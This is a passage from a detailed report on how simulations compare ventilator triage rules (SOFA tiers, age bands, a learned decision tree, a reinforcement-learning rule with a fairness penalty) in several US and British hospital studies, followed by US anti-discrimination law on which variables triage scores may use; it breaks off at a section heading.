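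4. Apply the rule. At ten each morning the program ranks the patients who need a ventilator and gives out the 250. Under most of the rules, patients whose next assessment is not yet due keep theirs. Anyone who misses out dies in the simulation. If a patient stops needing a ventilator during the day, someone else can have it the next morning.
5. Count the survivors, and compare the people who missed out by age, sex, race, neighbourhood and illness.
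6. Repeat the whole surge 10,000 times for each rule. Most rules break ties by lot, and a different draw on one morning changes who is waiting on the next.

In 2023 Walsh and colleagues counted only 1,671 ventilated patients in the same hospitals and months, and the 2026 paper does not explain the difference.

| Rule | Variables counted | When patients are ranked again | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
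| First come first served | time of intubation | never | – |
| Lottery | none | new draw every day | – |
| New York | SOFA | days 2 and 5, then every 2 days | lot |
| New York, improved | SOFA, with the lowest tier split in three | days 2 and 5, then every 2 days | lot |
| Saskatchewan | SOFA, long list of excluded illnesses | every 3 days | pregnancy, health care work, age, lot |
| Maryland | SOFA and its trend, severe illness, pregnancy | days 1, 2 and 5, then every 2 days | age, lot |
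| Pittsburgh | SOFA, severe illness, essential work, deprived neighbourhood | every 3 days | age, lot |
| University of California | SOFA, severe and major illness, pregnancy, critical work, recent surgery | every 3 days | lot |

The researchers had to simplify some of these policies. For instance, they could not reproduce the risk estimates in Pittsburgh's 2021 policy, so the platform uses Pittsburgh's earlier SOFA bands.

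The rules also differ in several ways. If Maryland's rule saved more people than New York's, the reason could be its illness points, its use of age to break ties or its more frequent scoring.

### What the method found in New York's rule

Walsh and colleagues kept the platform's results for a separate article, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Their published results for these hospitals concern New York's rule, which they simulated in 2023 with an earlier version of the method.

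The simulated shortage began on 31 March 2020, lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. On average, 164 of them went without a ventilator or lost one, and 44% of those 164 had survived in reality, which amounts to 73 excess deaths. Nearly all of the 164 lost their ventilators at a reassessment, and the machines went to newly arrived patients, of whom 35% survived. The difference between 44% and 35% could be chance (*P* = 0.06), but there was no sign that the rule moved ventilators to people more likely to live. Taking ventilators from 164 of the 674 patients at random would have caused about 68 excess deaths.

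The fault was in the lowest tier, which combined patients whose organs were failing badly with patients who had been on a ventilator for a week or more and were moderately ill or no longer improving. The rule drew lots among the whole tier. The second group made up 45% of the people who lost ventilators, and 61% of that group had survived in reality.

The improved version splits the tier by that day's SOFA score and takes ventilators first from patients who score above 11 after a trial period. It took ventilators from 188 people, more than the original rule did, because the original left some ventilators with patients who soon died, and their deaths freed the ventilators anyway. But only 25% of the 188 had survived in reality, so excess deaths fell from 73 to about 47. The researchers designed the improved version on the same patients they tested it on, so the improvement would probably be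 smaller elsewhere.

### Why beds have to be tracked over time

Many simulations treat all the patients from a surge as if they had arrived together and turn away a fixed share. The Boston study that compared a score with 10,000 lotteries worked this way. The Rochester simulation in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* did the same with random batches of 20 patients.

A simulation that uses every patient from a surge includes people who fell ill when ventilators were not scarce. Walsh and Pradhan (2023), in *The Importance of Incorporating Patient Throughput in Crisis Standards of Care Simulations*, studied 911 COVID-19 patients on ventilators, 573 of whom needed one during the two weeks of shortage. The University of California's rule would have added points for chronic illness to the scores of 12% of the 911 but only 8% of the 573. A simulation based on all 911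 would therefore overstate how often chronic illness lowers a patient's priority.

A simulation that runs over calendar time can also track how long each patient occupies a bed. In *The value of triage during periods of intense COVID-19 demand*, Wood, Pratt and colleagues (2021) simulated a British intensive care unit with 20 beds, using death rates and lengths of stay from 9,505 real admissions. They generated arrivals from a model of the epidemic to test several courses it might take. Their triage rules used only age. Younger patients were more likely to survive, but survivors stayed longer, with a median of 12 days against 9 for patients who died. The gap between the means was larger, about 19 days against 12 in the researchers' fitted curves, because some survivors stayed for many weeks.

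Suppose the 20 beds are full for 100 days. If the unit takes patients of all ages in the order they arrive, it can admit about 127, of whom 75 survive. If it takes only patients under 60, it can admit about 120, of whom 86 survive. Someone who ignored length of stay would expect 91 survivors. The longer stays of survivors therefore cancel about a third of the expected gain from triage.

In the full simulation, the unit sometimes had free beds, and the results were worse. The table shows results for three ways of giving priority to patients under 60 during an epidemic slowed by a long lockdown.

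| Rule | Deaths after refusal | Deaths after losing a bed | Deaths in intensive care | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First come first served | 303 | 0 | 100 | 403 |
| Never admit patients of 60 or over | +65 | 0 | −50 | +15 |
| Admit them only if at least 3 beds are free | +16 | 0 | −21 | −5 |
| Admit them, but discharge them if a younger patient needs the bed | −54 | +61 | −19 | −11 |

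(The last row does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

In the simulation, more people died under the strict age limit than with no triage. Longer stays alone would only have reduced the limit's benefit, so the extra deaths must have come from beds that stood empty while the unit turned older patients away. The unit admitted 27% fewer patients than under first come, first served. A simulation that doesn't model time would have missed this effect because it fills every bed at once.

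The best rule prevented only 11 of 403 deaths. With unlimited beds, 226 patients would still have died, so the rule prevented about 6% of the 177 deaths that enough beds would have prevented.

### What happens to patients who are refused

In the main runs of the New York platform, every patient who is refused a ventilator or loses one dies. Walsh and colleagues also ran versions in which only 90% or 70% of such patients who had survived in reality die. These patients leave the simulation whether they live or die, so excess deaths fall by the same proportion under every rule. The change therefore can't affect which rule comes out best. At 70%, the 73 excess deaths under New York's rule would become 51, and the 47 under the improved version would become 33.

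A simulation that assumes everyone refused a ventilator will die can rank triage rules in the wrong order if some patients are much more likely than others to survive without one. Suppose one patient has an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator and a 40% chance on oxygen through a mask, while another has a 60% chance with a ventilator and a 5% chance without. A rule that ranks patients by their chance of survival on a ventilator chooses the first patient, and the expected number of survivors is 0.85. Choosing the second gives 1.0. The assumption hides this and makes rules that favour the least ill look better than they are.

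Wood and colleagues assumed that 99% of patients without a bed die, including those discharged early to make room. They acknowledge that this is too pessimistic for someone who loses a bed on day 19 of a 20-day stay. Under their best rule, 61 deaths followed early discharge. If half of those patients had lived, the rule would have prevented about 41 deaths instead of 11.

### Missing measurements

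Like the 2023 simulation, the New York platform counts unmeasured organs as healthy. In *The Hidden Bias of Missing Data in Crisis Standards of Care*, Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) examined the same hospitals' records and found that patients were more likely to lack at least one of the six organ scores during the shortage than in the rest of the surge. The brain score was missing most often. Doctors may have limited their time at the bedside, and during the shortage 42% of the patients received paralysing drugs, which make the brain examination impossible.

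If a rule scores patients once, a missing value makes a patient look healthier and raises their priority. If it compares scores over time, the error can go either way. Suppose a patient has 3 points for the brain and 5 for the other organs on two consecutive days. If nobody examines the brain on the first day, the score rises from 5 to 8 and the patient seems to be getting worse. If nobody examines it on the second day, the score falls from 8 to 5 and the patient seems to be recovering. New York's rule can take a ventilator away for a worsening score, and this accounted for 47% of the patients who lost out in the 2023 simulation.

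Statisticians often fill gaps by estimating each missing value from the patient's other data. Zhu and colleagues object that the usual methods assume the gaps are unrelated to the strain on the hospital. In *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, such estimates predicted deaths less well than assuming that missing values were normal, probably in part because doctors skip tests when they have no reason to suspect a problem. That reasoning doesn't hold for every organ. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* rejects assuming normal oxygen levels for 5,796 stays by ventilated patients as not "clinically defensible", since these patients were on ventilators because they could not breathe well enough.

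Counting missing measurements as normal is reasonable for finding out how a rule would work in practice, because a hospital in a crisis will have the same gaps and may well treat them the same way. But it is a poor way to find out how well SOFA could work if staff measured everything.

### Patients who never reach the records

Records of ventilated patients leave out everyone who never got a ventilator. Some refused one, some died before getting one, and doctors judged others too ill or not ill enough. A simulation based only on these records can't show how a triage rule might help or harm these people.

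The British death rates show how this can mislead. The risk of dying in intensive care rose with each age group, from 15% among patients under 40 to 60.5% among those in their seventies, but then levelled off at 60.1% among those aged 80 or over. This is most likely because doctors admitted only the fittest people over 80, who made up just 3% of admissions. If a new rule admitted more people of that age, their death rate would probably be higher than the simulation assumes.

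Selection into hospital records can also differ between groups. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 425,000 emergency visits in Boston, where deaths in hospital were recorded only for admitted patients. It therefore models each patient's risk and the doctors' decisions together, assuming that doctors admit anyone whose risk exceeds some threshold. The estimated threshold for intensive care was a 5.1% risk of death for women and 4.5% for men. By these estimates, a man with a 4.8% risk would appear in the intensive care records, but a woman with the same risk would not. A triage simulation built on those records could treat men and women identically and still overlook women whom the hospital had not admitted to intensive care.

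The difference is small and may not reflect bias. Women might, for instance, arrive more often when intensive care is full. But ignoring selection can make predictions less accurate. In artificial data where the researchers knew every outcome, a standard model fitted only to patients with recorded outcomes had an AUC of 0.72 for patients without recorded outcomes, compared with 0.79 for the joint model.

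### A different disease

About 41% of the New York patients in the simulated shortage survived, compared with 72% of the ventilated patients in the Rochester simulation, two-thirds of whom did not have COVID-19. The same rule could rank patients well in one of these populations and badly in the other.

Length of stay also affects the results. If survivors in the British unit had stayed 9 days on average instead of 19, filling the 20 beds with patients under 60 would have saved about 30 more people in 100 days, rather than 11. Wood and colleagues warn that new treatments such as dexamethasone, a steroid that reduced deaths from COVID-19, could change both death rates and lengths of stay during a single pandemic. Planners can't know these figures in advance, but they can run the simulation with several plausible sets and see whether the same rule performs best each time.

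### What to ask of a simulation

Some of the choices that affect a result are easy to overlook, and a reader can check for them.

- What is the rule competing against? The New York platform's lottery draws again every morning among everyone who needs a ventilator. If one patient in ten loses out each day, someone who needs 12 days has only a 28% chance of keeping the ventilator throughout. A rule that beats this lottery might not beat one that draws once and lets the winners finish.
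- What does the margin of error include? The 2023 simulation gave a range of 152 to 176 patients losing out under New York's rule. That range covers only the luck of the draw. It says nothing about how different another hospital or another disease might be, and running the simulation a million times would not help.
- Did the researchers leave out any runs? Walsh and colleagues average the 95% of runs with the shortest shortages. If a rule occasionally led to a very long shortage, this would make it look better than it is.
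- How many people are in each group? The simulated New York shortage included only 82 Black patients, so a finding of no racial gap could miss a substantial one.
- Can anyone else run it? Wood and colleagues published their code, and Walsh and colleagues have put their rules online. A hospital that has its own patients' records could replace the New York ones and find out whether the same rule still saves the most people.

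## What do simulations show when variables are added?

Two simulations based on hospital records have added age to a ventilator rule, with conflicting results. In the Bronx, a rule using both age and SOFA did worse than one using SOFA alone. In Rochester, New York, ranking patients by age saved more people than any rule based on SOFA.

### A rule learned from 807 patients in the Bronx

Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, used the records of 807 COVID-19 patients who received ventilators at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx. Of these patients, 543 died. The researchers tested New York's triage rule on them and also used machine learning to create a new rule.

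They started from a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions about something that keeps changing. The model lists the states a patient can be in (such as a SOFA score of 9 and rising), the choices doctors have in each one, and the chance of moving from one state to another. The computer then works backwards from the last decision.

Suppose a ventilator taken from one patient saves 0.3 lives on average when given to another. At the second assessment, patients who are improving have a 50% chance of surviving if they keep the ventilator, and patients who are getting worse have a 5% chance. The best choice is to let the improving patients keep their ventilators and reassign the others. At the first assessment, a new patient is equally likely to end up in either group. Starting the patient on a ventilator gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 expected survivors, which is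 more than 0.3, so the patient should get a trial. Without a second assessment, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275, and the patient should be refused.

A table of the best choice for every state could be too long for staff to use in an emergency, so the researchers restricted the computer to decision trees. These are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the SOFA score is above a certain number. Patients with the same answers get the same priority. There are only two priority levels, and within each level ventilators go to patients in order of arrival.

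The table shows the deaths with 180 ventilators and how far they exceeded the original 543.

| Rule | Deaths | Excess deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree using SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |

New York's rule prevented about two of the 42 excess deaths, and the tree prevented 11. This fits what Walsh and colleagues found in other New York City hospitals, where the same rule did no better than taking ventilators away at random.

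The tree refused 191.7 patients on average. Assuming all of them died, about one in six would have lived with a ventilator, compared with one in three of all 807 patients. First come, first served refuses patients without regard to prognosis, so about one in three of those it refused would have lived with a ventilator, and its 42 excess deaths imply only about 130 refusals.

Grand-Clément and colleagues then also gave the computer the patients' demographic data and chronic illnesses. The number of deaths hardly changed. The new tree used only SOFA, whether SOFA was rising or falling, age, and body mass index (weight relative to height). It did not use any of the chronic illnesses.

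Adding age alone made the result worse, because the tree then denied ventilators to 233.5 patients instead of 191.7. Denying more patients saves lives only if others with better chances of survival use the ventilators, and that did not happen often enough.

Grand-Clément and colleagues ran the decision trees with more data to inform the debate about which facts a hospital should use, not to propose a policy. Race was not among the variables, and they report no results by race, so the simulation cannot show whether adding age would have helped or harmed Black and Hispanic patients in the Bronx.

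### Five rules compared in Rochester

*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, by Herington, Shand and colleagues, used 3,707 admissions of adults who went on ventilators at three Rochester hospitals between April 2020 and May 2021. The researchers compared existing rules, and two simple ones they added, with a lottery in a simulated shortage of one ventilator for every two patients. They did not fit any of the rules to these patients.

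The program pairs patients at random and gives the ventilator to the one with higher priority, drawing lots if they tie. Anyone who misses out dies. If both patients would survive on a ventilator, or neither would, the choice does not affect the number of survivors. It matters only when exactly one would survive, which happens in a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, where *p* is the survival rate. In those pairs a lottery picks the right patient half the time, while a rule does so with a probability equal to its AUC. Each pair contains two patients, so the gain over a lottery per patient is

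*p*(1 − *p*) × (AUC − 0.5).

In Rochester *p* was about 0.73, so *p*(1 − *p*) was about 0.2, and even a perfect ranking would save only 100 more people per thousand than a lottery. The last column of the table gives the AUC that each result implies, calculated with the formula.

| Rule | Variables | Lives saved per 1,000 patients, compared with a lottery | Implied AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age bands | age, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 0.65 |
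| Colorado | SOFA bands, chronic illness, age | 26.3 | 0.63 |
| SOFA alone | SOFA, every point | 16.7 | 0.58 |
| New York | SOFA, in three tiers | 13.1 | 0.57 |
| Maryland | SOFA bands, severe chronic illness | 8.5 | 0.54 |

The two rules that counted age did best. New York's tiers did poorly, partly because 86% of patients were in the top tier, so about three in four pairs of patients tied and went to a lottery. SOFA alone, which uses every point of the score instead of grouping patients into tiers, saved 3.6 more people per thousand than New York's rule.

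Maryland's rule added information about chronic illness to SOFA and saved fewer people than New York's. Herington and colleagues attribute this to its small number of bands, but their data suggest another reason. Among patients with the same SOFA score and age, the odds of survival rose about 5% with each additional point on the chronic illness score. If that is right, Maryland's extra points for severe illness lowered the priority of people who would have lived. The result may come from patients on ventilators after planned operations, whom the researchers could not identify. There would be few such patients in a real surge.

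Two versions of the paper give a rough test of adding age to a single rule. The earlier version, from March 2024, describes Colorado's rule as using SOFA bands and an index of chronic illness, but not age. That rule saved 14.7 people per thousand. The published version keeps the same SOFA bands but includes age in the index, and its rule saved 26.3 per thousand. Other details of the index may also have changed, so age may not account for the whole difference.

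Age bands also saved the most years of life, about 3,400 per thousand patients, compared with 2,700 for Colorado's rule and about 400 for New York's. The researchers used national life-expectancy tables to estimate how long each survivor would live, and adjusted for chronic illness. In the population as a whole, saving lives did not conflict with saving years of life.

These gains depend on how many ventilators there are. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, using age bands saved only five more people per thousand than a lottery, and about three more than New York's rule.

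### Who gained in Rochester

| Rule | Share treated: Black | Hispanic | White | Lives saved per 1,000 in the group: Black | Hispanic | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age bands | 59.8% | 64.8% | 46.6% | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado | 56.5% | 61% | 47.8% | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| SOFA alone | 51.8% | 55.2% | 49.7% | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 50.4% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
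| Maryland | 50.8% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

(The paper gives 60.13% as the Hispanic share under Colorado's rule, but with a margin of error from 61.1% to 61.5%, so the first number is probably a misprint.)

Every rule saved more people than a lottery in all three groups. But under age bands the gain was more than 20 times as large for Black patients as for White patients, and larger still for Hispanic patients. This was mainly because Black and Hispanic patients were younger, with average ages of 56 and 53, compared with 64 for White patients.

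Age bands affect how many of a group survive by changing both how many ventilators the group gets and which of its members get them. Herington and colleagues report shares treated, lives saved and survival rates, which can be used to estimate the two effects separately. The table gives the results per 1,000 patients in each group, compared with a lottery.

| Group | Change in ventilators | Lives gained or lost through that change | Lives gained because younger members got them | Total |
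| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +98 | +74 | +27 | +102 |
| Hispanic | +148 | +121 | +23 | +144 |
| White | −34 | −24 | +29 | +4 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The second effect is about the same size in every group, because younger patients survive more often whatever their race. White patients lost 34 ventilators per thousand, but 77% of those who still got one survived, compared with 71% of White patients overall. The higher survival rate slightly more than made up for the loss. In the 100-bed example, better selection did not make up for group B's loss.

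Some of these rates are based on few people. There were only 152 Hispanic admissions, so 144 lives per thousand is about 22 people. The equivalent figures are about 59 people for Black patients and about 12 for White patients. The paper's narrow margins of error account only for chance in the random draws, not for these small numbers.

Rochester's Black and Hispanic patients may also have been unusual. They had slightly lower SOFA scores than White patients when they went on ventilators, whereas several other studies found the opposite. Herington and colleagues suspect that poorer Black and Hispanic patients tended to go to the city's other hospital system. The researchers also had no record of do-not-resuscitate orders, which could have lowered White patients' survival rate.

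These gains come with fewer ventilators for older patients. Under age bands, a patient over 85 could get a ventilator only if the other patient in the pair was also over 85, and then only by winning the lottery. By the paper's figures, about one in 40 patients over 85 got one, compared with half under a lottery alone.

### Did age predict badly in the Bronx?

Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest that age did not help their rule because it is not a good predictor of death among these patients. Their own data do not fit this explanation well. Survivors averaged 60.0 years old, and patients who died averaged 66.4. If ages in the Bronx varied about as much as in Rochester (a standard deviation of 16 years), this gap gives an AUC of about 0.61. That is weak, but so are most triage scores, and it is close to the 0.62 that Hermsen and colleagues reported for age and SOFA combined in St Louis.

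The lower survival rate in the Bronx does not explain the difference either. Only 33% of the Montefiore patients survived, but *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the survival rate, is 0.22 for Montefiore and 0.20 for Rochester, so there was about as much to gain from a good ranking as in Rochester. With half as many ventilators as needed, a ranking with an AUC of 0.61 would save about 24 more people per thousand than a lottery.

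The disease doesn't explain why age helped less in the Bronx than in Rochester either. All the Bronx patients had COVID-19, while two-thirds of Rochester's did not, so age might matter less in COVID-19. But *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) found a benefit from using age among COVID-19 patients, although it was not designed to test this explanation. It simulated a 50% shortage among 998 patients on ventilators in the Chicago area, all with COVID-19. Choosing the youngest first left 34.7% of patients alive, compared with 31.1% under a lottery and 32.9% under a rule that ranked patients by SOFA tier. The gain over the lottery was 36 lives per thousand patients, more than in Rochester. Herington and colleagues also varied the proportion of COVID-19 patients in their simulation and found little change, except when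 using SOFA alone.

The more likely explanations are in the way the Bronx rule was built.

One problem is that the model had to learn from few patients. If it sorts patients into ten clusters with similar age, SOFA and illness, it has to estimate the chance of moving from each cluster to each of the ten by the next assessment. That makes 100 probabilities from 807 patients, or about eight patients per probability, so overfitting is likely. Using fewer clusters makes the estimates more stable but groups together patients who differ. Herington's age bands avoid this problem because nobody fitted them to the data. The researchers assumed, correctly, that younger patients do better.

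Also, a decision tree divides patients at cutoffs, whereas age bands rank them. Based on the ages and survival rates in the Rochester paper, a rule that put everyone under 65 ahead of everyone else, and drew lots within each half, would save an estimated 21 people per thousand, compared with 29 for the full set of bands. A single cutoff therefore keeps nearly three-quarters of the benefit when half the patients must go without. It does worse when the shortage is milder. If a tenth of patients must go without and half are over the cutoff, the rule does not determine which of those older patients should miss out. A rule that refuses more people than the shortage requires can also leave ventilators idle, as the strict age limit did in the British simulation.

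The Bronx shortage was milder than Rochester's. Under first come first served, about 16% of the patients who would have survived died for lack of a ventilator, compared with 50% under Rochester's lottery. In a shortage of that size, Rochester's age bands would save somewhat more than five people per thousand, or only a handful of the 807 patients. A badly placed cutoff could easily cause more deaths than that.

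The tree also used changes in SOFA over time, while Rochester's simulation used only the initial score. A patient whose organs are recovering on the fifth day will probably survive whether they are 50 or 70, so age adds less to the prediction once doctors can see that recovery. This would explain why age was less useful in the Bronx, but not why adding it increased the number of deaths.

Adding correct information cannot reduce the number of survivors if a hospital makes the best use of it, but the Bronx result means planners cannot assume this when a computer has to learn the triage rule.

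### The Bronx rule on other patients

A third simulation tested the Bronx rule, including age and body mass index, on patients it had not learned from. Li, Mao and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (2025), used 11,773 intensive care admissions at Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in and around Chicago, and kept the 5,271 most recent for testing. The simulation follows patients from day to day, with 40 ventilators and a peak daily demand of 85. Nobody loses a ventilator once they have it.

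The table gives the number of survivors as a percentage of those who would have survived if there had been enough ventilators, and the share of each group that was treated.

| Rule | Survivors | Black patients treated | Hispanic patients treated | White patients treated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 75.2% | 75.7% | 76.1% | 75.7% |
| Bronx tree | 76.2% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 75.6% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 81.7% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
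| SOFA tiers | 80.9% | 73.6% | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| SOFA tiers and severe illness, ties by age | 82.0% | 74.3% | 82.0% | 78.8% |
| Learned rule, 38 variables | 84.8% | 72.5% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| The same with a fairness term | 85.4% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 82.8% |

The Bronx decision tree performed barely better than a lottery and, like a lottery, treated Black and White patients almost equally. Its cutoffs were set for patients in the first wave of COVID-19, two-thirds of whom died, and they hardly distinguished between later patients in another city.

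Here SOFA tiers did better than age, unlike in Rochester and in Bhavani's Chicago study. This is probably in part because patients with low scores seem to have needed their ventilators for less time, which left more for others. With the same 40 ventilators, SOFA tiers treated 77.9% of all patients, while youngest first treated 75.7%, about as many as the lottery. The Rochester simulation uses pairs of patients and doesn't track time, so it doesn't count this benefit.

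Prioritizing the youngest patients gave Black patients more ventilators than a lottery did in both the Rochester study and this one. In Bhavani's study, it gave Black patients about an average share and Hispanic patients more. It did not lower Black patients' priority in any of the three studies, but their estimates of how many lives it saved differed.

### Do more survivors mean less equality?

Herington and colleagues found that rules that saved more lives also had a wider gap in lives saved between racial groups. They argue that this is a poor reason to choose New York's rule, the most equal of the five, because it would deprive Black and Hispanic patients of large gains and do little for White patients. Philosophers call this levelling down.

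Their figures support a weaker version of this. Among the 3,707 admissions, moving from New York's rule to age bands would save about 49 more Black patients and 20 more Hispanic patients, but about 25 fewer White patients. The number of White patients saved per thousand would fall from 13.5 to 4.4, which amounts to about 25 people because three-quarters of the patients were White. In a pure case of levelling down nobody gains from equality, but here more Black and Hispanic patients would survive. Someone can still prefer age bands because they save more people in total, but that is an argument about numbers, and the families of those 25 patients would have some reason to object if it were presented as an argument about equity.

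Among White patients, New York's rule saved more lives, but age bands saved about 2,560 years of life per thousand patients, compared with about 370 under New York's rule, because the patients who survived under age bands were younger. The overall figures do not show this trade-off between lives and years.

Which group seems to lose also depends on the measure. Herington and colleagues adjusted survival rates to what they would be if every group had the same mix of ages. Age bands, the rule that helped Black patients most compared with a lottery, still left them with the lowest adjusted survival, at 68%, compared with 71% for White and 74% for Hispanic patients. When everyone got a ventilator, the adjusted rates were 82%, 85% and 89% respectively, differences that could have been chance, so the rule did not cause most of the gap.

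In a Chicago study by Bhavani and colleagues, choosing the youngest patients first saved the most lives, and it also resulted in Black patients surviving at about the average rate. Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for the other two groups, and 21% of them had a severe chronic illness, compared with 9%. Under SOFA tiers, 29% of Black patients survived, compared with 33% of all patients. Adding chronic illness to the tiers, with age as a tie-breaker, raised overall survival to 34% but left survival among Black patients at 29%.

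The same tiers lowered Black patients' chances in Chicago but not in Rochester, partly because Rochester's Black patients had lower scores than its White patients. The hospitals also measured SOFA at different times. Rochester used the 24 hours before a patient went on a ventilator, and Chicago used the worst readings from the first 24 hours in intensive care. A rule's effect on equality may therefore depend on when staff take the measurements, as well as on which variables it includes.

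The learned rule at Northwestern is the clearest case of extra variables widening a racial gap. It is a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of numbers until its choices do well on training cases. It uses 38 facts about each patient, including vital signs, demographics and chronic illness. In training it gained a point for each patient who left hospital alive, lost a point for each who died, and received a small penalty for using a ventilator. It saved more people than any existing rule, but it treated 72.5% of Black patients and 84.5% of White patients.

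Li and colleagues then changed what the program was trained to achieve and left the facts about each patient as they were. They added a penalty that grows as the racial mix of patients on ventilators departs from the mix of patients who need them:

penalty = Σ *n* × log(*n* / *m*),

where the sum runs over four racial groups, *n* is a group's share of the patients who need ventilators and *m* is its share of those who get them. If the shares match, each logarithm is zero and so is the penalty. The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 12 points to 3, and the number of survivors did not fall. That can happen when many patients have similar prospects, since a hospital can then change who goes first among them without losing lives.

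To apply the penalty, the program keeps a running count of how many patients of each race have needed a ventilator and how many have received one. Unlike the kidney equation, which used race to predict kidney function, the program does not use race to predict who will live. But a patient's priority can depend on the counts for their group, so two patients with the same illness could be treated differently on the same day. Staff could not find this out by reading the rule, whereas they could with a decision tree or a table of points.

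## Which variables does the law allow?

An American hospital would have trouble using the fairness term in Northwestern's learned rule, because federal law lets a hospital rank equally ill patients differently by race only in very rare cases. By contrast, federal officials have had little power since July 2026 to act against a score that ignores race, even if it leaves Black patients with fewer ventilators.

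### Different treatment and unequal effects

Four American laws matter most. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 does the same for disability, and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 for age. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act combines these bans for health care and adds one on sex discrimination. These laws apply to nearly every hospital because nearly all receive federal money.

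Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when a rule sorts people by a protected trait or someone chooses the rule to disadvantage a group, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule has unequal effects. Rosenbaum (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* that the first regulations under Title VI, issued soon after the law passed, covered both.

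| What the score uses | Protected trait in the rule itself | Who loses priority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate cut-off for each race | race | patients of the other races |
| Points for age | age | older patients |
| Points for a listed chronic illness | often disability | people with the illness (more often Black patients in Boston, but not in Miami) |
| SOFA alone | none | among others, patients whose creatinine was already high |
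| A neighbourhood index | none | patients from richer areas |

Unequal effects alone never made a rule illegal. A hospital could defend the rule by showing that it served a legitimate purpose and that a less harmful rule would not serve it as well. In the example of 100 beds, ranking by chronic illness gave group B 40 beds instead of the 50 it would get in a lottery, but saved ten more people. If A and B were racial groups, the hospital would cite the ten extra lives saved, and its critics would look for another neutral rule that saved as many people with a smaller gap in beds. The hospital would have no defence if chronic illness made no difference to survival.

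### The complaints of 2020

On 28 March 2020 the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) warned hospitals and states not to deny care because of stereotypes about disabled or older people, or judgements about their quality of life. Alabama was the first state to settle a complaint. Its 2010 plan had told hospitals not to offer ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia, and the state dropped it in April. Pennsylvania settled later that month, Tennessee in June and Utah in August.

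HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) reports that six states revised their crisis standards as a result of this work, and describes Utah's revision as protecting against age and disability discrimination. Federal officials helped the states rewrite the standards, so no judge had to decide which variables a triage score may include.

The officials mainly objected to turning people away because they belonged to a category. HHS says a triage flowchart may discriminate if it predicts how a patient will respond to treatment without assessing that patient individually. It may also discriminate if it makes no allowance for how a disability affects the score, or for the extra time a disabled patient may need to respond. The need for extra time affects any rule that takes ventilators away after two days without improvement. The allowances Massachusetts made in October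 2020 for patients with chronic kidney disease or impaired speech are of the kind HHS describes.

Many serious chronic illnesses count as disabilities in American law, so giving points for a diagnosis, as the first Massachusetts table did, is legally riskier than asking doctors how likely a particular patient is to survive the present illness. HHS rewrote its section 504 regulations in 2024, and Texas, Florida and Alaska sued over them. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the two sides asked the court to void the parts on community integration. The rest, including the ban on hospitals denying treatment out of bias against disabled people, would stay in force.

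### What section 1557 requires of hospitals

The 2024 rule under section 1557 includes a provision on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. The term covers paper flowcharts as well as software and AI, and HHS gives crisis standards of care as an example. The provision has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools.
- It must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
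- For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first duty took effect in July 2024 and the other two on 1 May 2025. A triage score that gives points for age falls under all three. A score that uses only SOFA and a lottery probably falls under only the first because it does not include race as a variable, even though SOFA ranks some Black patients too low.

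What counts as "reasonable" depends on the hospital. HHS expects more from a large hospital with a computing department than from a small clinic. It also considers whether staff used the tool as its developer intended. A hospital that suspects a tool uses race must check public sources or ask the developer. Finding out is hard with language models, which have no list of variables, and may become harder with ordinary software. According to Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, federal officials proposed in December 2025 to stop requiring developers of certified health software to disclose details of their AI tools, and planned to make the change final in August 2026.

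HHS scrutinizes race more closely than age, calling race "highly suspect" and age more likely to have a clinical purpose. It lists the race-adjusted kidney equation as discriminatory and suggests that hospitals switch to the race-free one. It also says that tools for heart surgery and fractures may discriminate by race, although specialist societies have kept race in some of them for accuracy. A hospital that follows such a society still has to show what it did to reduce the risk of discrimination.

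Section 92.210 survived a court challenge to other parts of the 2024 rule. On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi voided the rule's provisions to the extent that they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the provisions struck down, and says that the other provisions "remain in force". In June 2026 HHS said it would go on enforcing the rule's protections for race, age and disability. Nothing since appears to have removed section 92.210.

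### When may a score count age?

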